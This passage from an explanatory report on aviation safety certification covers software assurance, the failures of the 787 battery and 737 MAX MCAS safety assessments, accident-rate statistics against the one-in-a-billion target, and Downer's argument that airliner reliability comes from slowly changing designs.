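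The good record is weaker evidence about DO-178 itself. Rushby lists other possible reasons for it, including thorough accident investigation, slow changes in aircraft design, and manufacturers' long experience. The record also pools hours from many different programs, and none of those hours come from a new one. As in the February 29 example, a long clean history doesn't rule out failures in circumstances that have yet to arise.

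The claim also leaves out failures that ended safely. The National Research Council describes two from 2005. On an Airbus A340, faulty logic kept a failing fuel computer in control even though a working backup was available. One engine lost power and another began to fluctuate before the crew landed in Amsterdam. On a Boeing 777 out of Perth, a software flaw meant that a unit did not account for an accelerometer failure it had already recorded. The pilot received contradictory speed warnings, and the airplane climbed 2,000 feet while he was trying to descend.

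### Mistakes in the requirements

The most important exclusion is software that meets its requirements when the requirements are wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds and aquaplaned. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took nine seconds. People died when the airplane ran off the runway and hit an embankment. The official report blamed the crew for not abandoning the landing, although its recommendations noted the software's deficiencies.

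The design was meant to prevent reverse thrust in the air. The developers' rule could do this without side effects only if every airplane with an uncompressed landing gear leg was airborne, which was not true at Warsaw. Checking the code against the rule could not have revealed this problem. The tests would have passed because testers took the correct answers from the same requirements. MC/DC would have shown that each landing gear signal worked as intended. Extra computers built to the same requirements would also have blocked reverse thrust.

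Daniels and Tudor list other accidents of this kind. In 2007, an A320 overran a runway at São Paulo after the pilot pulled back only one of the two thrust levers. A requirement concerning the position of both levers contributed to the accident. The control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes also met its requirements.

Rushby concludes that essentially all flight software failures come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This supports DO-178 as a way of getting the code right. It also means the common claim about airliner crashes leaves out the main way software contributes to them.

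### China Airlines Flight 202

On June 14, 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots quickly applied full manual braking and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) report in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no other event of this type.

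The landing does not count against the claim about crashes, because nobody was hurt and the airplane survived. But it shows how little a long record can prove about one program. Even 8.7 million flights without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight.

Manufacturers also try to limit the harm that a software fault can do. They can add a simple monitor that shuts out a computer giving dangerous commands, or a timer that restarts one that has stopped responding. They can give each copy of a program data from different sensors, although working sensors usually produce similar readings. They can also use dissimilar software, written by separate teams. DO-178C treats dissimilar software as extra protection on top of the other checks, because it is usually impossible to measure how much the versions differ.

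European and American regulators disagree about how much of this protection to require. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA told a meeting it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared fault that could disable all flight controls. EASA says it requires independence, but not specifically dissimilar software. It never formally issued the draft paper containing its position. Daniels and Tudor consider the evidence for dissimilar software weak. As of 2022, the FAA and EASA were still trying to agree.

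## When have certified safety assessments been wrong?

Safety assessments that the FAA accepted for two recent Boeing airliners, the 787 and the 737 MAX, soon proved wrong in service. Batteries on the 787 overheated at roughly a hundred times the predicted rate. On the 737 MAX, Boeing had rated the malfunction of a new flight-control function two classes below catastrophic, but that malfunction led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both errors came from wrong assumptions, not from mistakes in multiplying failure rates. Engineers had misjudged what a failure would do, how often it would happen, and whether it could spread or disable the backup.

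### How Boeing assessed the 787's batteries

Each 787 carries two eight-cell lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that can supply electricity on the ground. Boeing hired the French company Thales to design this part of the electrical system, and Thales hired GS Yuasa of Japan to make the batteries.

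The technology was new to large airliners, so the FAA wrote nine special conditions for it, which took effect in November 2007. One required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", which engineers call thermal runaway. A cell in thermal runaway vents hot gas and flammable liquid.

According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing's functional hazard assessment listed two failure conditions for the batteries: venting with smoke and fire, classed as catastrophic, and venting or smoke without fire, classed as hazardous. Boeing's engineers knew of only one cause of fire, overcharging, so they required protections that would keep the probability of overcharging below 10⁻⁹. They knew of several causes of venting without fire, including a short circuit inside a cell, and set a limit of 10⁻⁷ on the probability of smoke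 or gas.

To estimate how often a cell would vent, GS Yuasa looked at about 14,000 industrial cells it had built to a similar design, none of which had failed. From this record, Boeing put the rate of venting at about one per 10 million flight hours, which matches the guideline for a hazardous condition.

As with the software tests described earlier, a record without failures only sets an upper limit on the rate. For a confidence level C and T hours without a failure, the limit is:

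−ln(1 − C) ÷ T

At 95 percent confidence, this gives three divided by T. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) criticizes GS Yuasa for using 60 percent, which gives only 0.92 divided by T. GS Yuasa may have taken that level from a Japanese standard for mass-produced electronic parts of nearly identical design. At 95 percent, the same record would have supported a rate of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, more than three times the figure Boeing used.

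### Three failures in about a year

On January 7, 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston. A mechanic found two small flames at the front of the auxiliary power unit's battery. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the airplane climbed over Shikoku, Japan. The crew landed at Takamatsu, and four passengers suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. Authorities grounded it until Boeing had modified the batteries. On January 14, 2014, a cell vented in a modified battery on a 787 parked at Narita.

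The ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate depends on where the count stops. The range in the table's last column is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated as if the failures were random and independent.

| Period | Ventings | Fleet flight hours | Observed rate per flight hour | Observed ÷ predicted | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To January 16, 2013 | 2 | 52,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | About 380 | 47 to 1,400 |
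| To January 14, 2014 | 3 | 250,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 120 | 25 to 350 |

The longer period gives the better estimate, though it mixes two versions of the battery. Ending the count at a failure overstates the rate somewhat, but the lower end of the range stays at 25. If Boeing's figure was per battery rather than per airplane, all the ratios fall by half. All three failures happened in January, so cold weather may have contributed. If it did, the failures were not fully independent and the true range is wider. Even allowing for all this, the predicted rate is far from the observed rate, and the choice of 60 percent confidence explains only a factor of about three of the difference.

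At a hearing in April 2013, Michael Sinnett, Boeing's chief engineer for the 787, defended the estimate. AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (2013) quotes him as saying that such an event early in a fleet's life "doesn't automatically change our assumptions". That would be a reasonable response to one failure. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one failure in 52,000 hours is about 1 in 190, but the chance of two or more is about 1 in 74,000.

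The larger error was treating the industrial cells as representative of the airplane's. Their chemistry was slightly different, which GS Yuasa argued could change the effects of a failure but not its likelihood. The company also judged that the two kinds of cell would work under similar conditions, but the NTSB found no documented comparison of how each would be charged, discharged and stressed. Only the airplane's cells go through repeated changes of altitude, for example, so a perfect record in a factory or a power station is little evidence about failures that only flying causes.

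Later counts of battery failures are incomplete. Gizmodo reported that a Qatar Airways 787 made an unscheduled landing after another battery failure and that neither the FAA nor the NTSB investigated. An FAA spokeswoman said the agency doesn't consider a failure an "event" if the steel box around the battery contains it.

### Which event was supposed to be one in a billion?

Press reports attached different probabilities to the battery failures. Quartz, a business news site, presents 10⁻⁹ as Boeing's estimate for a battery fire. The Daily Beast's *New Report Points to Risk With Boeing 787 Battery* (2013) gives one in 10 million hours as the estimate for thermal runaway. Sinnett used the same figure for a short circuit, and Skies, an aviation magazine, reported that the NTSB had used it for smoke. The official reports make it possible to separate them:

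| Figure per flight hour | Event | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| About 10⁻⁷ | A cell vents | Boeing's estimate, based on the industrial cells |
| Less than 10⁻⁷ | The battery gives off smoke or gas | Boeing's design requirement |
| 10⁻⁹ | The battery overcharges, which could start a fire | Boeing's design requirement |
| None | A short circuit inside one cell starts a fire | Boeing believed that this could not happen |

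The one-in-a-billion figure was therefore a target for overcharging, and the NTSB found that the Boston battery had not overcharged. Only the Boston failure produced flames, so it is also wrong to say that a one-in-a-billion fire happened twice. Boeing left the fire that occurred out of its calculation, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. This is a worse flaw in the assessment than underestimating the fire's probability, which is what the press version implied.

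### A battery test without the ground wire

Boeing relied mainly on one test for its belief that a short circuit could not start a fire. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and the neighboring cells warmed up but did not vent. Boeing concluded that thermal runaway would not spread from one cell to the next. The companies said they had run other nail tests on whole batteries, but the NTSB received no records of them.

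The battery in the 2006 test was a preproduction model, and its metal case was not electrically grounded, although it is on the airplane. This difference mattered because a failing cell can swell and touch a metal bar inside the battery. If the case has a ground connection, a current of 1,000 amperes or more can then flow through it and create arcs like those in welding, which heat the neighboring cells.

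After the failures, both countries' investigators repeated the experiment. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) describes two tests, and the Japanese board ran three.

| Who ran the test | Case grounded? | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of the equipment bay in flight | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 86°F | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
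| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 158°F | Yes |
| NTSB, 2014 | Yes | About 52–57°F | No |
| NTSB, 2014 | No | 158°F (the battery's maximum) | Yes |

GS Yuasa's test had neither the heat nor the ground wire, so it was about the mildest version of the experiment. Six tests are too few to show exactly when a failure spreads, and the NTSB's test of a cool, grounded battery shows that grounding alone does not always make it spread. Sparks from the test equipment also set off flames in both of the Japanese board's grounded tests, although heat had already spread to a second cell by then. Even so, the results varied too much for any single test to have supported Boeing's conclusion.

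Boeing and FAA representatives testified that they had thought the special condition on thermal runaway was relevant only to venting with smoke and fire, and that only overcharging could cause such venting. The certification plan therefore didn't include an internal short-circuit test that might have corrected this conclusion. The FAA approved the plan in January 2007.

Three warnings preceded Boeing's safety assessment. In March 2006, the FAA wrote that lithium-ion batteries were significantly more prone than older types to internal failures that end in thermal runaway. In November 2006, a development battery caught fire at a supplier's site. Investigators suspected a short circuit inside one cell, followed by overcharging of at least one other. In July 2009, a cell vented during a system test. Boeing's assessment, dated ten weeks later on September 16, 2009, still relied on the record of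 industrial cells that had never failed.

Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, argues that the 2006 fire and the 2009 failure both contradicted the assessment and that nobody at Boeing or the FAA noticed. This is fair for the 2006 fire, which involved more than one cell. The 2009 failure is weaker evidence because it stayed within one cell, as Boeing expected, and Boeing cited it in support of its position. The NTSB answered that the 2009 test was not designed to find out whether a failure could spread.

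The mistake affected several steps of the assessment. Boeing listed short circuits as a cause but left out their worst effect, so it classed them as hazardous, although a battery fire was catastrophic by its own definition. It also in effect treated the eight cells as independent. It reported that no single failure could have a catastrophic effect, but the Boston fire began with a short circuit in one cell. A correct failure rate alone would not have made this design acceptable, because the ban on single failures with catastrophic effects applies however low the failure rate is.

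### What Boeing changed

Investigators never established what caused the short circuits. Possible causes included metal particles from manufacturing, damaged insulation between the electrodes, and deposits of metallic lithium. Boeing couldn't be sure of preventing another short circuit, so it redesigned the battery with three layers of protection. The first makes a cell less likely to overheat. The second insulates the cells from each other, and the third is a sealed steel box that vents gases outside the airplane.

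The Narita failure tested these changes. The first layer didn't stop a cell from overheating, but the second and third layers worked, according to the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014). The other seven cells kept their voltage, nothing outside the box was damaged, and the battery could still have supplied the power needed for flight. The redesigned battery's safety, unlike the original's, didn't depend on an accurate estimate of how often cells fail.

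### How Boeing rated the danger of MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which changed how the airplane handles at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle gets too high, MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface on the tail.

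On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near the town of Ejere. On both flights, a sensor gave a falsely high angle-of-attack reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing anticipated MCAS activating when it shouldn't, and classed this failure as major in normal flight. That classification permits a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. It also allowed MCAS to act on one sensor, although the airplane has two, because the single-failure ban covers only catastrophic conditions.

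The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the control column, and use the trim switches to move the stabilizer back. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would recognize a runaway stabilizer, a fault 737 pilots already trained for, and switch off the electric trim. Boeing therefore saw no need to train them on MCAS, and most didn't know it existed.

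Boeing checked these assumptions in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but its engineers didn't simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this in service. On the real airplane, the sensor's false reading also triggers the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews therefore had to handle several problems at once, rather than the single one given to the simulator pilots. Like the battery test, which was run without the ground wire, the simulation left out what made the real failure dangerous.

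Boeing was in effect using the pilots as the backup for a single sensor. The sensor fault that triggered MCAS also made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening. This is a common-cause failure, even though one of the affected components is the crew. The method did little to help engineers find it, because it treats a crew action as either succeeding or failing.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' response. It also faulted FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots' responses without clearly telling them how to account for several alerts at once, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

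Boeing had evidence against its assumption about reaction time. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, compared with the assumed time of about four seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic", which is also the name of the hazard class that would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

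### The change that made MCAS stronger

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and it acted only if the airplane was also pulling a high g-force. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS could also act more than once. If the pilots used the trim switches and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later. Boeing assumed several activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would correct each movement in turn.

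Boeing reviewed the hazard of the stronger version of MCAS internally and kept it in the major class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment and the system safety assessment, which other people relied on. It also found that nobody had adequately reviewed the design assumptions again or identified how the changes could add to the crew's workload. Separate groups at the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, and nobody there evaluated the function as a whole.

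The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) summarizes the panel's finding that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposed certification work properly. In 2015, according to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design didn't change.

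After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on a directive restating the procedure pilots should follow for a runaway stabilizer. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

The FAA (2021) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor as the first safety issue Boeing had to correct and its repeated commands as the second. The revised software compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it can't move the stabilizer farther than the pilots can counter with the control column.

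In this case the list of failure conditions was adequate, since it included unwanted activation. The severity class was wrong, and so was the assumption that the pilots were an independent backup. The sensor's failure rate hardly mattered, because even an accurate rate could have met the limit for a major condition, and the airplane would have been just as dangerous.

### The 2020 law and the 2024 guidance

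In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. They must also report later design changes. The FAA has to approve the individual company engineers who do delegated work. For critical design features, it must itself check a safety assessment's assumptions about human behavior before delegating the assessment's review.

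These provisions closely match the problems with the 737 MAX. They would have required Boeing to explain MCAS and its stronger version to the FAA, and the FAA to examine the four-second reaction time. The rule on checking assumptions covers only human factors, so it would not have applied to the battery error, which concerned the physics of whether one cell can ignite another.

The FAA's 2024 guidance on assumptions, described earlier, covers more than human factors, but much of it wasn't new. Boeing had used the "Arsenal" draft of the same guidance when it assessed the 787's electrical system. Under that draft, manufacturers were already supposed to identify and justify their assumptions, and to build "extra conservatism" into the analysis or the design if they could not. The NTSB found that Boeing's analysis didn't appear to follow this advice. The 2024 circular makes the instruction official,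 but the 787 case shows that a company can work from such an instruction and still miss a critical assumption.

The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers discuss their key assumptions with the FAA while planning the certification, and that the documents link each special condition to the relevant hazards, design requirements and tests. For the 787, these links would probably have shown reviewers that the condition on thermal runaway lacked a necessary short-circuit test, since a missing test is easier to notice than a possibility nobody considered.

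### Misuse of the method, or a limit of the method?

There is strong evidence for reading these cases as ones where the method works but people at Boeing and the FAA misapplied it. Guidance already warned against relying on unvalidated assumptions, and engineers knew that lithium-ion cells could short-circuit internally. A test pilot had taken too long to respond to MCAS, and Boeing failed to update its documents consistently after making MCAS stronger. In both cases, somebody had the information needed to question the assessment before any passenger flew.

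The other reading is that a safety assessment can't reveal its own missing assumptions. If engineers leave a branch out of a fault tree, the remaining branches still add up to a number, and nothing about that number shows that a branch is missing. Sinnett made a similar point in Boeing's defense, saying that the company could not account for every kind of short circuit, particularly the "unknown unknowns". The sociologist John Downer has argued along these lines about aviation in general.

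Reviewers don't reliably catch what an assessment misses. Several independent reviews of the battery assessment, by Boeing's authorized engineers and by the FAA, missed the problem. Ladkin found it hard to understand how anyone could overlook something so obvious, and suspected groupthink. The problem looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, but reviewers always work without hindsight, so this doesn't strengthen the case for relying on them.

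The first reading explains these two failures better. The short circuit was not an unknown unknown, because Boeing had it in the analysis and was wrong about its effects. But the second reading says more about how far to trust a calculated probability. Any such figure holds only if the assumptions are right, so the chance that they are wrong has to count as well:

total rate ≈ calculated rate + (chance that an assumption is wrong × failure rate if it is wrong)

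Suppose Boeing's engineers had been 99 percent sure that the industrial cells were a fair guide. Suppose also that, if they were wrong, cells would vent at about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, close to the rate seen in service. The second term would then be 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷, which is the entire allowance for a hazardous condition. For a catastrophic condition with the same fallback rate, the engineers' chance of being wrong could be no more than 1 in 10,000. Few people could justify that much confidence in an assumption about new technology, and one nail test is far too little evidence for it.

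Better review can reduce the chance that an assumption is wrong, but engineers usually have more control over the consequences if it is. For assumptions that could greatly reduce safety if wrong, the version of ARP4754 in use when Boeing developed the 787 suggested showing that the design limits the harm an error can do. Boeing later added such limits to both the 787 and the 737 MAX. It put a steel box around the 787's battery, whose failures nobody could fully explain, and limited MCAS on the 737 MAX so that pilots could overcome it by pulling on the control column.

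## Does the accident record meet the target, and what explains it?

Airliners as a group meet the overall target behind the one-in-a-billion rule. In the ten years to 2025, fatal accidents that began with a failed system or component happened roughly once per 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the rate the British regulators' target allowed. Researchers disagree about why the rate is so low. The sociologist John Downer credits decades of learning from failures in designs that change slowly, while others give more credit to design rules, analysis and new technology.

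### The figures for 2025

The world's large commercial jets made 33.1 million flights and flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). They had 36 accidents, three of them fatal. A regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people in the two aircraft. A cargo 747 veered off a runway in Hong Kong and hit a ground vehicle, killing two people. In Louisville, Kentucky, the left engine of an MD-11 freighter separated from the wing during takeoff, and 14 people died.

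This list omits the worst crash of the year, that of an Air India Boeing 787 just after takeoff from Ahmedabad on June 12. Only one of the 242 people on board survived, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), and 19 died on the ground. Boeing leaves out any accident whose cause is still undetermined. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) does the same, but *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, IATA, includes the crash. IATA also counts propeller-driven airliners, which had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets.

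| Source | Aircraft covered | Flights in 2025 | Fatal accidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Jets over 60,000 pounds, except Soviet, Russian and Chinese types | 33.1 million | 3 |
| Airbus | Mostly Western-built jets with more than 40 seats | 35.2 million | 3 |
| IATA | Jets and turboprops | 38.7 million | 8 |

### Comparing the record with 10⁻⁷

Three accidents are too few to compare with a target, so a longer period is needed. For 2016 to 2025, Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents, and its regional tables attribute five of them to the failure of a system, a component or an engine. The summary gives no total of flight hours for the decade, but dividing each region's accidents by its accident rate gives about 285 million flights. At 2.3 hours each, slightly below the 2025 average, they come to about 650 million hours:

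5 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁸ hours) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This is about one-thirteenth of 10⁻⁷, the limit that British regulators set for all catastrophic system failures together. With only five accidents, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, but all of it lies below the limit.

The count of five is open to question. It appears to include the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash, since the only fatal accident in the table for eastern and southern Africa killed 157 people and is labelled a system failure. The table for Asia and the Pacific lists no fatal system failures, so the Lion Air crash must be in another category, although MCAS was involved in both crashes. Counting Lion Air as a system failure would raise the total to six.

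The category also doesn't match what section 25.1309 covers. It includes manufacturing and maintenance mistakes, which the safety assessment mostly leaves out of its calculations. But an accident like the one at Warsaw, where the software blocked reverse thrust, could count as a runway excursion instead. IATA also puts a growing number of accidents in a miscellaneous category because their final investigation reports are missing or incomplete.

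The overall accident rate is now so low that none of this changes the result. If all 31 fatal accidents had been system failures, the rate would be about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the target of 10⁻⁷. Reaching 10⁻⁷ would have taken 65 fatal accidents.

### Why the record can't confirm a single 10⁻⁹ claim

The same record provides almost no evidence of whether any particular failure condition is as rare as its manufacturer calculated. By Boeing's count, commercial jets have flown 1,969 million hours since 1959. If every jet had shared an identical failure condition with a probability exactly at the limit, it would be expected to happen about twice in those hours. Even if it had never happened, that would be too few hours to confirm the limit, and in reality each type of airplane has its own failure conditions and has flown only a fraction of the hours.

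The industry can also meet the overall target when one of its designs is bad. It did so in a decade that included both 737 MAX crashes. The MAX has had 0.27 fatal hull losses (crashes that killed people and destroyed the airplane) per million flights, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. The same table still lists a rate of zero for the 787 because it omits the Air India crash.

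### Downer's explanation

It is puzzling that airliners achieve failure rates too low for any practical test to demonstrate. Downer tries to explain how they do it in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) and develops the argument at book length in *Rational Accidents* (2024).

He starts with the weakness of tests. A test is informative only if it resembles real flight in every way that matters, and engineers can't be sure they have thought of every way. To find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, they run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds are freshly killed because thawed ones have lost moisture. People still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. The models that combine test results have a similar problem. A second engine counts as a backup for the first, but birds fly in flocks, so both engines can fail at once.

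Other scholars of engineering have replied that such worries seldom matter in practice. Walter Vincenti describes engineers as more interested in what is useful than in what is true, and Edward Constant observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this for ordinary products, where a small mismatch between test and reality has a small effect. But someone who claims a billion hours without failure has to account for events that happen once in a billion hours. In the essay *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls this the "march of nines". Each additional nine, such as going from 99.99 to 99.999 percent reliability, means anticipating events ten times as rare.

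He answers that regulators rely less on tests and models than their paperwork suggests. He argues that they look at how earlier airplanes performed, check that the changes in a new one won't make it worse, and assume it will be about as reliable as its predecessors. The method is "actuarial more than it is predictive", like an insurer's estimate based on past claims.

Boeing's engineers did something like this openly when they designed the 727. *Airplane Design for Reliability* (1963) describes how they estimated the delays that faulty parts would cause. They took the records of 82,187 departures by the older 707 and 720, then compared each component with its counterpart on the new airplane, considering its design, workload and surroundings. They estimated that the 727 would have 0.43 times the delays of the 707. Delays are easier to predict than crashes because they are much more common,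 but this is still a clear case of applying an old design's record to a new one. The comparison was itself a form of analysis, which Downer's contrast between comparison and analysis tends to obscure.

Predicting reliability this way doesn't explain how airliners became reliable. To explain that, Downer adds what Constant calls "recursive practice", which means investigating failures and using the results to refine the design. Large fleets reveal rare failures that no test would produce. The lessons are often narrow, such as how metal fatigues around a particular arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air, so they stay useful only if the next airplane is built in much the same way. Downer calls the industry's reluctance to depart from familiar designs "design stability".

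The figures alone don't support his claim in the essay that accident rates imply an average of more than a billion hours between failures for critical systems. The record above implies about one fatal system failure per 130 million hours for a whole airplane. Getting from that to a billion hours requires dividing the failures among many critical systems, and the usual figure of a hundred systems is an assumption.

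### How failures lead to changes

The learning Downer describes depends partly on law. In the US, manufacturers must report certain dangerous failures and defects to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of establishing that they happened. Airlines must also report specified failures, such as fires and engine shutdowns, within days.

Airlines collect far more information than this for their own use. A medium or large airline may receive tens of thousands of internal safety reports a year, according to Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management*. Most concern small things, such as a tool lost in the hangar, a circuit breaker in the wrong position, or a wrong number typed into a flight computer.

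Under international rules, the country where an accident happens investigates it, and the country that designed or built the airplane can take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticize the agency, as it did over the 787 and the 737 MAX.

If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. A directive might require an inspection every few hundred hours or a new part within two years. In urgent cases it can ground the fleet by forbidding flight until the problem is fixed. The FAA grounded the MD-11 within days of the Louisville crash.

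Each step can fail. For example, Eastern and the FAA knew about missing engine seals before Flight 855. IATA complains about missing investigation reports, and without them other operators don't learn what the investigators found.

### TWA Flight 800

On July 17, 1996, a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island about 12 minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapor had ignited in the nearly empty center wing tank. Air-conditioning equipment underneath had warmed the tank, making the vapor easier to ignite. Investigators never established the ignition source with certainty, but they thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring.

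Designers had accepted that a tank might contain flammable vapor and relied on keeping every source of ignition out of it. The NTSB named this approach as a contributing factor. If one spark can destroy the airplane, the argument for safety depends on designers having identified every way a spark could occur.

In 2001, the FAA required manufacturers to recheck their fuel tank designs for possible ignition sources. They found some that the original analyses had missed, and the FAA issued directives to remove them. In 2008, the FAA added a second layer of protection by limiting how much of the time a tank may contain flammable vapor. Manufacturers usually comply by feeding nitrogen-enriched air into the tank, which leaves too little oxygen for the vapor to burn. Airlines had until at least late 2017 to finish modifying their existing airplanes.

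Service experience revealed the hazard, as Downer's account would predict, but slowly. A center tank had already exploded on a Philippine Airlines 737 in Manila in 1990, killing eight people, and the modifications weren't finished until more than two decades later. The remedy applied fail-safe design. Since nobody could be sure of preventing every spark, the FAA wanted a spark to be harmless most of the time.

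### Concorde, composites and reactors

If slow change explains the record, airplanes that differ sharply from earlier designs should have worse records. Downer tests this with Concorde. Its speed required an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys, a nose that tilted down for landing and a higher cruising altitude than other airliners. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000.

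Concorde's one crash in 50,000 flights is a rate of 20 per million, while the average for all commercial jets since 1959 is 0.52 fatal hull losses per million. At that average rate, the chance of at least one such crash in Concorde's career would have been about 2.6 percent. This suggests that Concorde was less safe than average, but it is only one accident. Other incidents strengthen the case somewhat. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* reports that Concorde tires burst on takeoff four times between 1979 and 1981, and that sections of the tail came off on several occasions. A burst tire also set off the crash in 2000, about 20 years after those warnings, so the changes made in response to them weren't enough.

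Carbon-fiber composites and fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical linkages with electronic signals, are a harder case for Downer because both changed airliners substantially without obvious harm to safety. He answers that manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both promised to save weight and fuel. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers nevertheless regard the move to composites as radical, which Downer takes as a sign of how conservative the engineers are.

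That reply needs a way to measure novelty that doesn't depend on how the airplane turned out, or it can't justify counting Concorde as radical but not composites. Downer offers none, and in the door-plug essay he argues that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification" of an earlier design. He thinks safety therefore depends on a culture in which manufacturers willingly give up attractive ideas without a calculation to justify it. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, apparently because bolts were missing, he took such an ordinary mistake as a sign that Boeing was losing this culture.

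Downer mainly examines what other industries can copy from aviation, and he concludes that they can copy very little. The world had about 400 working nuclear reactors in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only about a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also vary much more than airliners, and builders adapt each one to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts argued that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer points out that, by the same logic, accident-free years at some plants have little bearing on the safety of others. He cites estimates that the actual rate is one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years.

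He concludes that engineers learned, over about 70 years, how to make one kind of airplane ultra-reliable, not how to make complex technology ultra-reliable in general. Anybody with a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning. Frontier AI, like most technologies, has no comparable record to build on.

### How much credit the rules deserve

Airbus' *Fatal Accidents*, a page of its accident statistics, calls the new technology in each generation of aircraft a key reason for the falling accident rate. Over ten years, the latest generation, whose fly-by-wire controls keep pilots within safe limits, had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with between 0.12 and 0.14 for the generation before it. The generation with a large change in how airplanes are controlled thus had a rate about two-thirds lower, which is difficult to explain if safety comes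 mainly from avoiding change.

The comparison is less useful for judging safety assessments. It covers accidents from all causes, and fly-by-wire limits mostly protect against pilots' mistakes rather than equipment failures. Airlines that fly newer airplanes may also have better training and maintenance.

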